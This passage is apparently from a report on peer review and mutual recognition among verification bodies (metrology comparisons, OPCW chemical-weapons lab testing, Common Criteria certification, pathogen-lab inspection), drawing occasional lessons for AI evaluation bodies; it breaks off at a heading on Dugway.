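Reviewing capability claims is also a large job. By 2016 the database held almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 claims, according to CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016). The working group made nine recommendations with 28 parts. BIPM's *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA* reports that institutes and committees had largely carried them out by the end of 2018. In October 2019, BIPM launched a new database with a single platform for submitting, reviewing and publishing claims. BIPM's *CIPM MRA* (2022) says the new database helped shorten reviews and publication delays.

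Since the 2016 review, the number of comparisons has grown by nearly half, while the number of claims has grown by only about a tenth. Some institutes have replaced many narrow claims with a few broad ones, so reviewers have fewer entries to read but must trust the institute over a wider range. The reforms have not cleared the backlog everywhere. In chemistry and biology, regions submitted 311 new or revised claims for the 2026 review, and BIPM listed dozens more from earlier years that were still in process.

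The mutual recognition arrangement saves work elsewhere. Without it, an institute might have to satisfy every foreign regulator separately, and two institutes that wanted to accept each other's certificates would need their own comparison. With 100 institutes, there are 4,950 possible pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2) for each type of measurement, but one linked set of comparisons can serve them all.

### Colleagues as reviewers

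Reviewers of an institute's claims come from institutes whose own claims need approval. In a specialised field, they may have known each other for decades. A reviewer who is too strict with a colleague this year could face the same treatment next year, and a region may prefer not to embarrass one of its members. The rules allow the region to choose the peers for a site visit and to review quality systems without involving any outside body.

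BIPM has a conflict of interest in the kilogram comparisons because it organises them, weighs everyone's standards, helps to write the reports and enters its own Kibble balance. In the 2024 round, the support group included people from the Danish and British institutes, neither of which submitted a result. BIPM's own result had a large uncertainty and supplied only about 3 per cent of the weight in the reference value. Both facts reduce the concern, but the conflict would be greater for an organiser with a more precise instrument.

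The 2024 round also had an exclusion that might look suspicious. China's institute sent two weights, and their results differed by 195 micrograms. The institute checked its work and found nothing wrong. BIPM and the institute then agreed to withdraw the weight with the strange result and keep the other. If the institute had sent only the withdrawn weight, its E_n would have been about 2.4. That weight may have changed mass before the first stability check, but nobody established that it did.

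The best reply is that outsiders can see all of this. Stock and colleagues published the rejected number, marked it on the charts and admitted they had no clear explanation for it. They also attached each institute's full measurement report, including its uncertainty calculations. A reader can put the weight back into the calculation and see how the result changes. The managers of the Washington DC forensic laboratory, by contrast, kept their examiners' dissent from the accreditor.

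Comparisons are also less vulnerable to politeness than document reviews are. A friendly colleague might overlook a gap in an institute's paperwork, but cannot easily hide a 50-microgram disagreement in a table that names both institutes. Many capability claims have no comparison of their own and so are less protected. For these, a region could reasonably ask a specialist from another region to join each site visit, since the second-stage reviewers mostly work from submitted evidence.

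However, publishing results that disagree does not settle what the disagreement means. The database entry for the second kilogram comparison, BIPM's *CCM.M-K8.2021*, lists its status as "Approved for equivalence". A regulator who read only this would not learn that the two most precise results were inconsistent with each other.

### Agreement on a shared error

A more basic objection is that all the institutes can agree on a wrong result. Adding 20 micrograms to each of the results from A, B and C in the invented example raises the weighted mean from 16.4 to 36.4, but leaves chi-squared at 10.3 and every degree of equivalence unchanged. Chi-squared and the degrees of equivalence depend only on the differences between results, so an error shared by all the institutes cancels out.

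When only some institutes share an error, comparing results can be worse than not comparing them. If A and B had copied the same faulty procedure and C had measured correctly, C would still get the failing score of 1.57. C's staff would then be under pressure to look for a mistake they had not made, and might eventually find an excuse to adjust their result.

CIPM acknowledged this limit in 1999, describing a reference value as usually a "close, but not necessarily the best, approximation" to the true unit. The history of the kilogram supports this caution. According to minutes from CCM (2022), the 2016 pilot study and the later reference values differed by about 30 micrograms. The average of a group of expert laboratories moved by several times the uncertainty of the 2019 reference value.

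Laboratories that share materials can also share errors. In the 2024 round, Taiwan's laboratory, CMS/ITRI, used a silicon sphere and took the sphere's volume and atomic properties from PTB's measurements. CMS/ITRI made its own measurements of the surface layer, but with reference samples that PTB had calibrated. If those calibrations were wrong, both laboratories would be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would be little evidence that either was right. The organisers left CMS/ITRI out of the reference value because Taiwan is not a member state of BIPM, not because of its dependence on PTB. If a laboratory in a member state had depended on PTB in the same way, its result could have been counted separately in the reference value.

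Japan's institute and PTB both used spheres from an earlier international project, which had determined some of their crystal properties. But the Japanese team measured its sphere's surface with different techniques and did not get PTB's low result in 2021. Two laboratories can therefore share some parts of a measurement and still be independent in the part that goes wrong. To judge this, a reviewer has to know where each input came from.

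The CCM tries to deal with the problem by requiring institutes to report how far a new result depends on their previous one, and by keeping the consensus value unless experiments using both physical methods agree. A faulty oxide measurement cannot affect a Kibble balance, which contains no silicon sphere. This is probably why the disagreement with NRC was so useful. If every participant had used spheres and PTB's reference samples, they might have agreed very closely on a kilogram that was wrong by about 15 micrograms.

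Independent methods are harder to find in AI testing, where two government evaluators may run the same software and use the same model to grade the answers. Metrologists can also use decades of theory to work out which errors two methods could share. Even so, PTB's mistake affected at least two rounds before its staff found it.

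## How laboratories are tested for chemical weapons analysis

National measurement institutes can publish their full measurement reports because measuring a kilogram involves no secrets, but laboratories that analyse chemical weapons have much less freedom to publish. Many belong to defence ministries, and some study nerve agents to protect soldiers from them. Yet one government may accuse another of a poisoning based on such a laboratory's findings.

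The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that has banned these weapons since 1997. It has its own laboratory, but it relies on laboratories it has designated in member states to analyse disputed samples. It chooses them largely by sending candidate laboratories contaminated soil or water and grading their analyses.

### Gaining and keeping designation

To be designated by the OPCW, a laboratory first needs accreditation, normally under ISO/IEC 17025, that covers the analysis of chemical warfare agents. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), it must also have entered at least three of the last five official tests, and its three most recent grades must be all As, or two As and a B. Once designated, it normally has to take a test at least once a calendar year. In March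 2026, 29 laboratories in 24 countries held designation, including Porton Down in Britain, Lawrence Livermore in the United States, two Russian state laboratories and an Iranian defence laboratory.

The standard is demanding. Suppose each test contains seven chemicals and a laboratory has a 95 per cent chance of correctly identifying each one. It would earn an A in about 70 per cent of tests and a B in about 26 per cent, so its chance of meeting the standard over three tests would be about 72 per cent (0.698³ + 3 × 0.698² × 0.257 ≈ 0.72). If it had a 99 per cent chance of correctly identifying each chemical, its chance of meeting the standard would be about 98 per cent.

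These rules cover environmental samples. The OPCW runs a separate programme for biomedical samples such as blood, and laboratories can join one or both (OPCW, 2025). An Australian defence scientist quoted in Defence Connect's *DST pursues technology to eliminate chemical weapons* said that a laboratory must pass two biomedical tests in a row and loses its status if it fails a later one.

### One test from sample to grade

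For each test, the OPCW usually recruits one laboratory to prepare the samples and another to assess the reports. Neither may enter that test as an ordinary participant, but each gets an A if it does its job properly. Under rules from OPCW (1997), a laboratory can count only one such A among its last three results, so it cannot keep its designation just by helping with tests.

The preparers add a few chemicals to soil, water or wipes taken from surfaces, usually at a few parts per million. They may also add contaminants that make the chemicals harder to find. *OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes a round from 2000 in which the soil contained a lot of fuel oil and the water contained polyethylene glycols, which are common industrial compounds. Each sample came with a blank, the same material without the added chemicals. The OPCW's own laboratory analysed the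 samples alongside the participants, but its senior chemist did not take part because he had been present when the preparers added the chemicals.

Participants are told the purpose of the test and given an invented scenario, much as they would be given the background to a real case. They are not told which chemicals to look for, and the possibilities are almost unlimited. They must report their results within 15 calendar days of the samples' arrival. Porton Down prepared the samples for the 56th test. Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* reported that Porton Down's staff spent months checking the quality of the samples.

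The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) require a laboratory to support each compound it names with consistent results from at least two different techniques. One is usually mass spectrometry, which breaks a compound into charged fragments and measures their masses. Closely related compounds can produce similar fragments, so a second technique helps distinguish them. The laboratory must submit all the supporting data and state whether it identified the compound from a reference sample, a database or its own interpretation. Konopski and colleagues made small reference samples of every compound they had found to confirm that each sample behaved identically to the compound it was meant to match.

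Each correct identification earns a point, and each omission loses one. Naming a chemical without enough supporting data also counts as an omission. But a laboratory fails the whole test if it reports even one relevant chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there. This stricter penalty makes sense because a false detection could start an international accusation, whereas if one laboratory misses a nerve agent, another may still find it.

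The table shows how this worked in the 58th test, which had seven chemicals and ran from October 2025 to March 2026.

| Grade | Chemicals identified with enough evidence | Score | Regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All seven | 7 | 12 |
| B | Six | 5 | 8 |
| C | Four or five | 1 or 3 | 3 |
| D | Three or fewer | −1 or lower | 2 |
| Failure | Any number, with a false positive or another broken rule | None | 0 |

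Participants saw the preliminary marks in February and had two weeks to comment or object. The OPCW then published every laboratory's name, its grade and the reason for each lost point. Any laboratory that made an error must explain the cause and what it has done in response before it can enter another test. The Dutch accreditation body has in turn accredited the OPCW's laboratory, which organises the tests, under ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for running proficiency tests.

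### The 2025–26 results

A South Korean defence laboratory prepared the 58th test, and a Spanish one assessed the reports. No other laboratory from either country took part, so neither could have favoured one from its own country. The participants included laboratories from China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, Britain and the United States. Governments that would not let each other inspect their defence research therefore accepted the same samples and the same marking.

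Most of the lost points came from weak evidence. Seven of the eight laboratories that received a B named all seven chemicals but did not support one of them well enough. The eighth, the Japanese laboratory, missed one. Hungary's military laboratory named all seven correctly but scored on none of them, so it received a D. OPCW (2026) listed its data as insufficient for every chemical. Nine of the 25 regular participants lost a point for the same compound, N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine, after naming it correctly. Such a pattern can point to a weakness in the field that no single laboratory would notice from its own grade.

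### Suspension and recovery

A designated laboratory that performs badly may lose its designation or have it temporarily suspended. In either case, the OPCW stops sending it real samples. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (2000) listed three suspended laboratories, in China, the Czech Republic and South Korea, all of which had received a C in the sixth test. It also recorded that Porton Down had failed the second test outright in 1996.

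In March 2026 four designated laboratories were under suspension. The OPCW did not name them, but exactly four laboratories had recent grades below the standard: one of India's two, and the laboratories of Japan, Poland and Romania.

The Polish laboratory shows how quickly a good record can worsen. It failed the 50th test, in 2021–22, after correctly identifying five of six chemicals but also reporting two that were not there (OPCW, 2022). It then earned an A, a B and another A, and was on the list of designated laboratories by August 2024. A C in the 57th test made its last three grades A, A and C, and it needs three more good results to remove the C from that record. It identified all seven chemicals in the 58th test, but this did not count towards the three because it entered as a trial participant, and trial participants receive no grade.

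### The Salisbury samples

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also fell ill. Scientists at Porton Down, a few miles away, identified a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. On 12 March Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible.

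Porton Down was a designated laboratory, but it belonged to the government making the accusation. Britain asked the OPCW for help, and a team arrived later that month. According to the OPCW's public summary of 12 April 2018, the team checked the identities of all three patients against official photographs, took their blood, and collected environmental samples in Salisbury. It kept the samples under a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each one and when. That record and seals on the containers make it hard to swap or contaminate a sample without leaving a trace.

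The team also obtained split samples, which are portions of samples that the British authorities had already taken. Another laboratory could analyse these and compare results to check whether Porton Down had analysed its material correctly. Split samples could not show that British officials had collected the material honestly, so the OPCW team also needed its own samples to test whether the agent was really in Salisbury and in the patients.

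The OPCW sent material to two designated laboratories. It does not disclose which laboratories work on a case, and all designated laboratories sign strict confidentiality agreements, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. Readers can still tell from the OPCW's published grades which laboratories have recently handled real samples, but not where the samples came from. Since 2016 a laboratory has been able to earn an A by analysing real samples well instead of taking the next test, and the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) marked such grades with a footnote.

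The OPCW's public summary confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and added that it was very pure. The summary left out the chemical's name and structure, which the OPCW put in a classified report available to all member states, including Russia, the accused government. Withholding the structure from the public kept it from people who might try to make the agent, but the public had to trust the OPCW's analysis without seeing the details.

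The comparison was less blind than a proficiency test because British officials had told the OPCW team which chemical they had found and shown the team their data. If the designated laboratories also knew what to expect, their task was easier than identifying an unknown compound, though they would still have needed good evidence to confirm the chemical's identity.

### Russia's objections

Russia denied any involvement and objected that Britain had refused to share samples or investigate jointly. It proposed a joint inquiry to the OPCW's Executive Council, which rejected it on 4 April by 15 votes to six, with 17 abstentions. Britain replied that a suspect should not help to run the investigation, and that the OPCW was already providing an independent check. That reply is reasonable about the investigation but less complete about the samples, since a third party could in principle have supervised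 a Russian analysis of a split sample.

On 14 April the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, citing confidential information, claimed that the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland had found BZ, an incapacitating drug, and one of its precursors in the samples. Lavrov pointed out that NATO countries had possessed BZ and complained that the OPCW had left the finding out of its report.

The OPCW replied four days later that its own laboratory had put the precursor into a control sample. The OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) describe how it sends control samples containing known chemicals along with the real ones and checks whether the laboratory finds them. The OPCW said that both laboratories had found the precursor, that they had found only the nerve agent in the Salisbury samples, and that the report did include the control result.

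The OPCW's explanation is much more plausible than Lavrov's, because it fits a procedure that member states had approved more than two years earlier. If it is right, the cover-up Lavrov alleged was a quality check that both laboratories had passed. But only governments with the classified report could confirm what it contained, and even they relied on the OPCW's account of what was in the control. Lodging a sealed list of the control chemicals with a neutral party before the analysis would make such an explanation easier to verify.

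The incident also showed that confidentiality agreements may not be enough. In October 2018 the Dutch government revealed that it had expelled four Russian military intelligence officers in April for trying to hack the OPCW's network, and that they had planned to travel on to Spiez. Russia denied this too.

Russian officials also argued that other countries could have made the agent, and some suggested that it had come from Porton Down. The OPCW's analysis could not settle this because it identified the chemical but not its maker. Porton Down's chief executive had said publicly on 3 April that his scientists had not established the source either. Britain based its accusation on intelligence and other evidence as well as on the chemistry. Russian officials therefore had a fair point about the limits of the laboratory results, but not a reason to doubt them.

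### What a grade can prove

This argument about origin shows both the strength and the limit of the OPCW's method. Porton Down could demonstrate that it identifies warfare agents correctly without revealing its defensive research, because it was tested on samples that others had prepared. An AI evaluator could similarly demonstrate its competence on harmless surrogate tasks. But Porton Down's grades could not show what else it kept in its stores, which the OPCW checks through a separate system of declarations and inspections.

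As with any proficiency test, a laboratory that earns good grades could still lie about a real sample under political pressure. Sending the same material to two laboratories in different countries makes lying riskier, and control samples help catch carelessness if the analysts cannot tell which ones they are.

Participants also know when a test is coming. The principal investigator at Lawrence Livermore told Forensic Magazine (*National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*) that staff start preparing their instruments and quality-control samples as the date approaches. Their ordinary work may be less careful than their test work. Control samples in real cases partly correct for this, but only for laboratories the OPCW chooses to use.

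A laboratory may also be able to avoid a bad grade by withdrawing before the end of a test, which is allowed if it gives a satisfactory explanation. Porton Down withdrew in 2020 after it had received the samples, according to a footnote in the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for Authentic Environmental Sample Analysis* (2022). The OPCW accepted the withdrawal without penalty but did not publish the reason. Porton Down may have had a good one, particularly in the first year of the pandemic. But a laboratory that has seen the samples may already know that it will do badly, so the OPCW should publish a short explanation whenever it accepts a withdrawal.

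A good record is also weaker evidence that a laboratory can identify substances unlike those in past tests. Novichok agents were not on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals when the Salisbury samples arrived, and member states added them in 2019. The OPCW is still developing an official test for toxins made by living things. According to OPCW (2026), it held seven exercises and one trial test between 2016 and 2024, and its second trial, on the plant poison ricin, ended in March 2026.

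## How security agencies assess one another under the Common Criteria

The OPCW can grade a laboratory because the people who prepared the samples know what is in them. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a firewall or a passport chip, and even the maker may not know the worst ones. The government agencies that certify IT products therefore check one another mainly by reviewing how each reaches its judgements. Some of these agencies keep secrets at least as sensitive as those of AISI and CAISI.

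### From the laboratory to the certificate

The Common Criteria is the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A new edition of the part on security functions came out in May 2026, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC 15408-2:2026* (2026). A vendor starts by writing a "security target", which states what the product protects and against which threats. A laboratory then examines the design documents, tests the product and looks for weaknesses. The depth of this work depends on the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7. A higher level means closer scrutiny, but not necessarily a more secure product.

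The laboratory may be private or public, but it needs accreditation and a licence from a national certification body. The certification body reviews the laboratory's plans and reports, questions its staff and issues the certificate. Many of these bodies belong to security or intelligence agencies. Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* places Canada's certification body in the Communications Security Establishment, which intercepts foreign communications. The NSA runs the American one.

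The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) is above both, and its members accept one another's certificates. "Authorising" members issue certificates, and "consuming" members only accept them. The CCRA had 36 members in August 2025 (Common Criteria Portal, *News and Events*), and more were due to join at a signing ceremony in September 2026 (ICCC, *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony*). The attraction is largely financial. Recognition spreads the cost of one evaluation over a worldwide market, as atsec (2012), a company that runs evaluation laboratories, pointed out.

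### Shadow certification

The CCRA Management Committee requires a country that wants to issue certificates to spend at least two years as a consuming member first. The country then undergoes a shadow certification, in which foreign certifiers examine how it supervised a real product evaluation. The process can take much longer than two years. Poland, for example, joined in December 2018 and gained the right to issue certificates in February 2023.

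The CCRA Management Committee's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020) requires a team of at least two assessors, each with at least two years' experience as a certifier in a national scheme. Other members may send observers. The applicant pays the team's costs whether it passes or fails, so the assessors have no financial reason to be lenient.

About four weeks before the visit, the assessors start reading the applicant's procedures for training certifiers, handling conflicts of interest and keeping decisions consistent across laboratories. They then spend up to two weeks at the applicant's offices. The applicant offers at least two evaluations that are finished or well advanced, and the assessors pick one to follow in detail.

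For that evaluation, the assessors may see everything the certifier used: the laboratory's work plans and technical reports, the certifier's comments on them, minutes of meetings and internal technical records. They interview the certifiers about how they settled contentious points. If the certifier and the laboratory meet during the visit, the assessors should attend.

The assessors should not independently review the laboratory's work, because ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation is supposed to cover that. They judge only whether the laboratory gave the certifier good enough evidence. If a laboratory missed a serious flaw but wrote a thorough and consistent report, the assessors would probably pass the certifier that accepted it.

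Another weakness is that the applicant can choose which evaluation to show its assessors, and it will naturally offer work it is proud of. The managers of the Washington forensic laboratory similarly had some control over what their assessors saw. If a body already issues certificates, assessors could instead pick a product at random from its public list. Peers periodically assess established certifiers, although the arrangement calls these assessments voluntary.

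### Secrets and adverse findings

The assessors and the applicant agree on non-disclosure terms before the visit. If the applicant cannot share part of a document, it must provide the relevant information in another form, such as a redacted copy. Assessors can also read files at the applicant's premises instead of receiving copies.

Secure areas are harder to deal with, because an agency may admit a visitor from one country but not another. Under the CCRA, if some participants cannot enter, the others should not go in to do assessment work without them. This gives all assessors the same access, but it can limit that access to what the least trusted visitor may see. An AI testing body that does classified work would face the same trade-off, and might do better with a smaller team drawn from close allies.

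The assessors also check how the applicant protects other people's confidential information. They ask to see complaints against it, partly to look for unauthorised disclosures. The certifier must keep its records for at least five years, in enough detail for someone to retrace each certification. AISI could meet this requirement without publishing dangerous test questions.

At the end, the assessors find the applicant compliant, conditionally compliant or non-compliant. They try to agree on the facts with the applicant and record any disagreement, including a minority opinion within their own team. An applicant with faults to correct has 30 days to propose remedies and six months to carry them out. Members then have 75 days to vote, and acceptance must be unanimous. If the assessors' report takes a month, an applicant that needs the full six months might wait more than nine months after the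 visit for a decision.

A single government can therefore keep an applicant out. The public learns only the result, because the report goes to the members and the procedure does not provide for publishing it. Applicants can be more candid as a result, but outsiders cannot tell whether an applicant passed easily or only after correcting serious faults.

### The narrowing of 2014

The CCRA of 2000 covered certificates up to EAL 4. The revised arrangement, ratified on 8 September 2014, lowered the general limit to EAL 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by BSI, Germany's IT security agency. Members still recognise certificates above that limit, up to EAL 4, but only if the laboratory used a collaborative protection profile. Agencies, vendors and laboratories write these profiles together, and each profile sets detailed requirements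 for one type of product, such as firewalls.

A country can still issue an EAL 4 certificate without such a profile, but other members should treat the certificate as equivalent to EAL 2 under the rule in the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*.

Part of the problem was that EAL 4 meant something slightly different for a smart card than for a large software product. The CCRA's managers agreed on a new direction in Paris in September 2012, and Common Criteria Portal's *CCRA Vision Statement* presented it as a way to write profiles that several governments could use when buying products. A month later, atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) said more bluntly that some nations had apparently decided they could not trust others' certificates at the levels they had previously accepted.

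As a laboratory operator, atsec had a commercial interest in the more demanding evaluations, but its explanation fits what the members did. They kept recognition where the examination was fairly shallow or where they had agreed in advance what laboratories should do. They gave it up where the result depended most on an individual laboratory's skill and the certifier's ability to judge it. Years of assessing one another had not created enough trust to keep recognition for those evaluations.

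A smaller group of countries kept broader mutual recognition. CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?* notes that European countries had a separate recognition arrangement, SOG-IS. It covered certificates above EAL 4 for smart cards and similar devices, where agencies and laboratories had worked out common attack methods over many years. This suggests that AI evaluators will find it easiest to recognise one another's results on tests they have designed together, and hardest on open-ended elicitation.

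### Europe's two kinds of review

The EU has since replaced its members' national schemes with a common one, EUCC. Its two main checks are peer assessment of the bodies that issue certificates and peer review of the national authorities that supervise those bodies.

The European Union requires certification bodies working at "high", the upper of EUCC's two assurance levels, to undergo peer assessment at least every five years, normally on site. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, must publish the reports, which is a clear improvement on the CCRA, whose reports are confidential.

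The EU's 2024 rules also cover what happens to existing certificates when a certification body or laboratory is found to have broken the rules. The national authority must identify the certificates that may be affected and can order new tests, including by a different laboratory. The certification body still decides whether each certificate stands, even if it was at fault, and this is the procedure's main weakness. Washington had no equally clear procedure for its forensic laboratory's past cases.

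Peer review of national authorities follows *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2540* (2025). Each team includes the European Commission and two authorities from other countries. The authority under review fills in a questionnaire, supplies documents and hosts a visit of up to three working days. It can object to a particular reviewer if it gives reasons. If it disputes the findings, the team must attach the authority's reply to the final report.

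The full report goes to a group of national authorities, and the public gets a summary. The reviewers must then destroy every other document they collected or wrote. This protects secrets but prevents anyone from checking later whether the reviewers missed something.

Germany volunteered for a pilot peer review in May 2025. ENISA's *The concept of Peer Reviews* reported that the pilot led to "interesting findings and follow-up actions". The formal reviews began in 2026, following the timetable in ENISA's *Planning of Peer Reviews for 2026*.

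| Authority under review | Dates in 2026 | Reviewing authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 17–18 March | Belgium, Poland |
| Germany | 5–6 May | Spain, Malta |
| Malta | 24–25 June | Slovakia, Cyprus |
| Belgium | 10–11 September | Austria, Croatia |
| Czechia | 9–10 November | Sweden, Italy |
| Sweden | 8–9 December | Netherlands, Cyprus (unconfirmed) |

By September, the first three peer reviews were complete, and ENISA had posted summaries for Slovakia and Germany. Each visit lasted two days. That may be enough to check whether an authority separates certifying from supervising, one of the main questions, but it leaves little time to examine technical decisions.

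The reviewers' interests are also closely connected. The timetable had Malta observing Slovakia's review in March and Slovakia reviewing Malta in June. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because 30 reviews over five years need 60 reviewing places, and each of the 30 countries must fill at least two. The Commission sits on every team and is not reviewed itself, which should make mutual leniency less likely.

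EUCC has also brought private companies into work that governments used to do, although at the "high" level national authorities may still issue certificates themselves or approve those of others. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that houses the national certification body, therefore overstated the change when it said that the EU's national bodies in the CCRA could issue no new certificates after 27 February 2026 and that private bodies would take over. The CCRA requires a government to perform or supervise certification, so its members created a procedure for recognising private bodies' certificates, with government oversight of each one.

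### Complaints about the system

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, stopped issuing certificates in 2019. It argued that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, which also depends on good design and a quick response to threats. It also cited limited demand from British developers and buyers. Although the agency no longer considers this work a good use of its own staff, Britain still accepts and relies on other members' certificates.

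Critics have long complained that evaluators spend too much time on documents and too little on attacking products. The collaborative profiles partly address this by specifying what laboratories must do for each type of product, and they also make results easier to compare. But vendors can prepare for a fixed set of tests, and attackers can use methods those tests do not cover.

Another complaint is that evaluations are slow while software changes quickly. A certificate applies to a particular version, so a vendor that fixes a flaw may then be selling a version that nobody has evaluated. Since June 2019, the CCRA has moved certificates to an archive after five years, which is still a long time for software. EUCC is stricter because it requires certificate holders to monitor their products for vulnerabilities and analyse any that appear. In a 2025 amendment, the European Union also addressed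 products that have not changed but face different threats. If such a product fails a reassessment, the certifier should withdraw its certificate.

Under both systems, vendors still usually choose and pay the laboratory, which is a long-standing conflict of interest. Private certification can make it worse. Combitech's *Current certifications* includes an information gateway developed by the defence company Saab and evaluated by Combitech's own laboratory. Combitech is a Saab subsidiary, so the developer, laboratory and certifier all belong to the same corporate group. This does not show that anyone was biased, and accreditation rules require safeguards for impartiality, but peer assessors should select cases like this one for themselves.

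### A flaw in certified chips

Certification does not guarantee that a product is secure, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells buyers that a certificate carries no warranty. For example, BSI had certified chips from the German chipmaker Infineon at EAL 5 or above, together with software that generated keys for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their partners revealed that the keys were much easier to break than they should have been. Estonia had used the chips in about 750,000 identity cards and had to suspend the cards' digital certificates.

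An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. To save time, Infineon's software chose only primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of many small primes, and k and a vary from key to key. This left a pattern that anyone could see in the public keys. Dividing a power of 65537 by 11, for example, always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10. Because M is a multiple of 11, the same is true of each secret prime, and of the product of two of them. Only about one ordinary key in five has either remainder. If someone had checked ten ordinary keys, the chance of all ten fitting the pattern would have been about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰).

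Shadow certification would probably have missed this. Assessors would have read the laboratory's report and BSI's comments on it, but under the CCRA's rules they would not have repeated the tests. If the papers described Infineon's unusual method of generating primes clearly enough, a cryptographer on the team might have asked why the company used it. A more reliable check would have been to give independent specialists a batch of keys and let them look for patterns. They would not have needed Infineon's confidential designs, since the Czech researchers found the flaw without them.

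Some flaws are harder to find, even for specialists with the chip in front of them. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab reported a different weakness in Infineon's software that let an attacker with physical access and specialised equipment copy certain security keys. By NinjaLab's count, it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. The laboratories that did them were experienced in testing chips for this kind of leak, so a visiting certifier who read their reports would have had little chance of noticing what they had missed.

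## Outside review of safety at pathogen laboratories and nuclear sites

Laboratories that handle anthrax or plutonium can do harm through the work itself, however accurate their results. AISI's July incident was a safety failure of this kind. The laboratories that missed the flaws in Infineon's chips, by contrast, endangered nobody while they were testing.

Governments check dangerous work mainly by sending inspectors with legal powers or by inviting outside experts to review it and advise. The United States requires its pathogen laboratories, including those the government owns, to undergo inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, reviews the protection of nuclear sites only when a government asks.

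### Compulsory inspection of pathogen laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates germs and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops, such as the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Congress laid its foundations in 1996, after someone unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and expanded it after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which covers threats to people, runs the programme jointly with the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which covers threats to animals and plants. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes this arrangement. The programme had 276 registered laboratories at the time.

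A laboratory must register before it can hold a select agent, and the FBI screens its staff. Inspectors visit before the first registration and before each renewal, at least every three years. The programme's policy is to make at least one more visit in between, and it aims to inspect laboratories at the highest biosafety level every year. A visit can range from one or two inspectors for a day to ten inspectors for a couple of weeks. Inspectors read safety plans and training records, interview staff and walk through the building with a checklist.

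The inspectors can enter without notice. If they find violations, the programme can propose a plan of corrections, or stop the work by suspending or revoking the laboratory's registration. It can also refer the laboratory to other officials for fines of up to $500,000 per violation, or to the FBI for criminal investigation.

Even so, a laboratory that receives two one-week visits in three years has inspectors on site for only about 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise the programme relies on the laboratory's own staff, who must carry out internal inspections. Staff know the work better than visitors do, but they may have stopped noticing its problems. *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covered internal inspections at 21 registered organisations. The organisations mostly carried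 them out, but the inspector general thought CDC could do more to make the inspections effective.

### The 2014 anthrax exposure at CDC

In June 2014 a CDC bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta was testing a faster way to identify bacteria. On 5 June a scientist treated anthrax with chemicals that were supposed to kill it. After ten minutes the scientist spread some of the material on growth plates as a check and left the rest in the chemicals. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, so the scientist started moving the remaining material to laboratories with lighter protection (CDC 2014).

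The method came from colleagues who had used it on *Brucella*, a bacterium that does not form spores, and who had waited 48 hours for growth instead of 24. Anthrax bacteria form spores, which are much harder to kill.

The scientist had planned to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser's door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June a second scientist took them out and found anthrax growing on one. CDC acknowledged that if the plates had gone into the steriliser, nobody would have discovered the mistake.

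CDC director Frieden told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff but later concluded that only about half of them could have been exposed. Nobody fell ill, and the risk was probably very small. When CDC repeated the full 24-hour treatment on 50,000 spores, only four colonies grew.

CDC's internal review was fairly frank. It put most weight on the lack of a written plan approved by senior scientists, but also disclosed that the same laboratory had sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006. The laboratory then introduced new checks only for DNA samples, so staff did not apply them to the 2014 experiment. Like the Washington forensic laboratory after its first suspension, it had corrected one fault without looking for similar ones.

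APHIS investigated separately for two weeks. A congressional committee released a summary of APHIS's findings on 14 July, three days after CDC published its own review. The inspectors had found expired disinfectant, dangerous germs carried in Ziploc bags, and potentially exposed workers whom nobody had examined for five days (Stobbe, 2014, *Second probe details more CDC anthrax lab problems*). The two accounts overlapped, since CDC had admitted to a confused response and inconsistent decontamination, but APHIS added details that an agency would be embarrassed to publish about itself.

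But they added them after the accident. CDC's director closed the laboratory on 16 June, about three weeks before APHIS reinforced the closure.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

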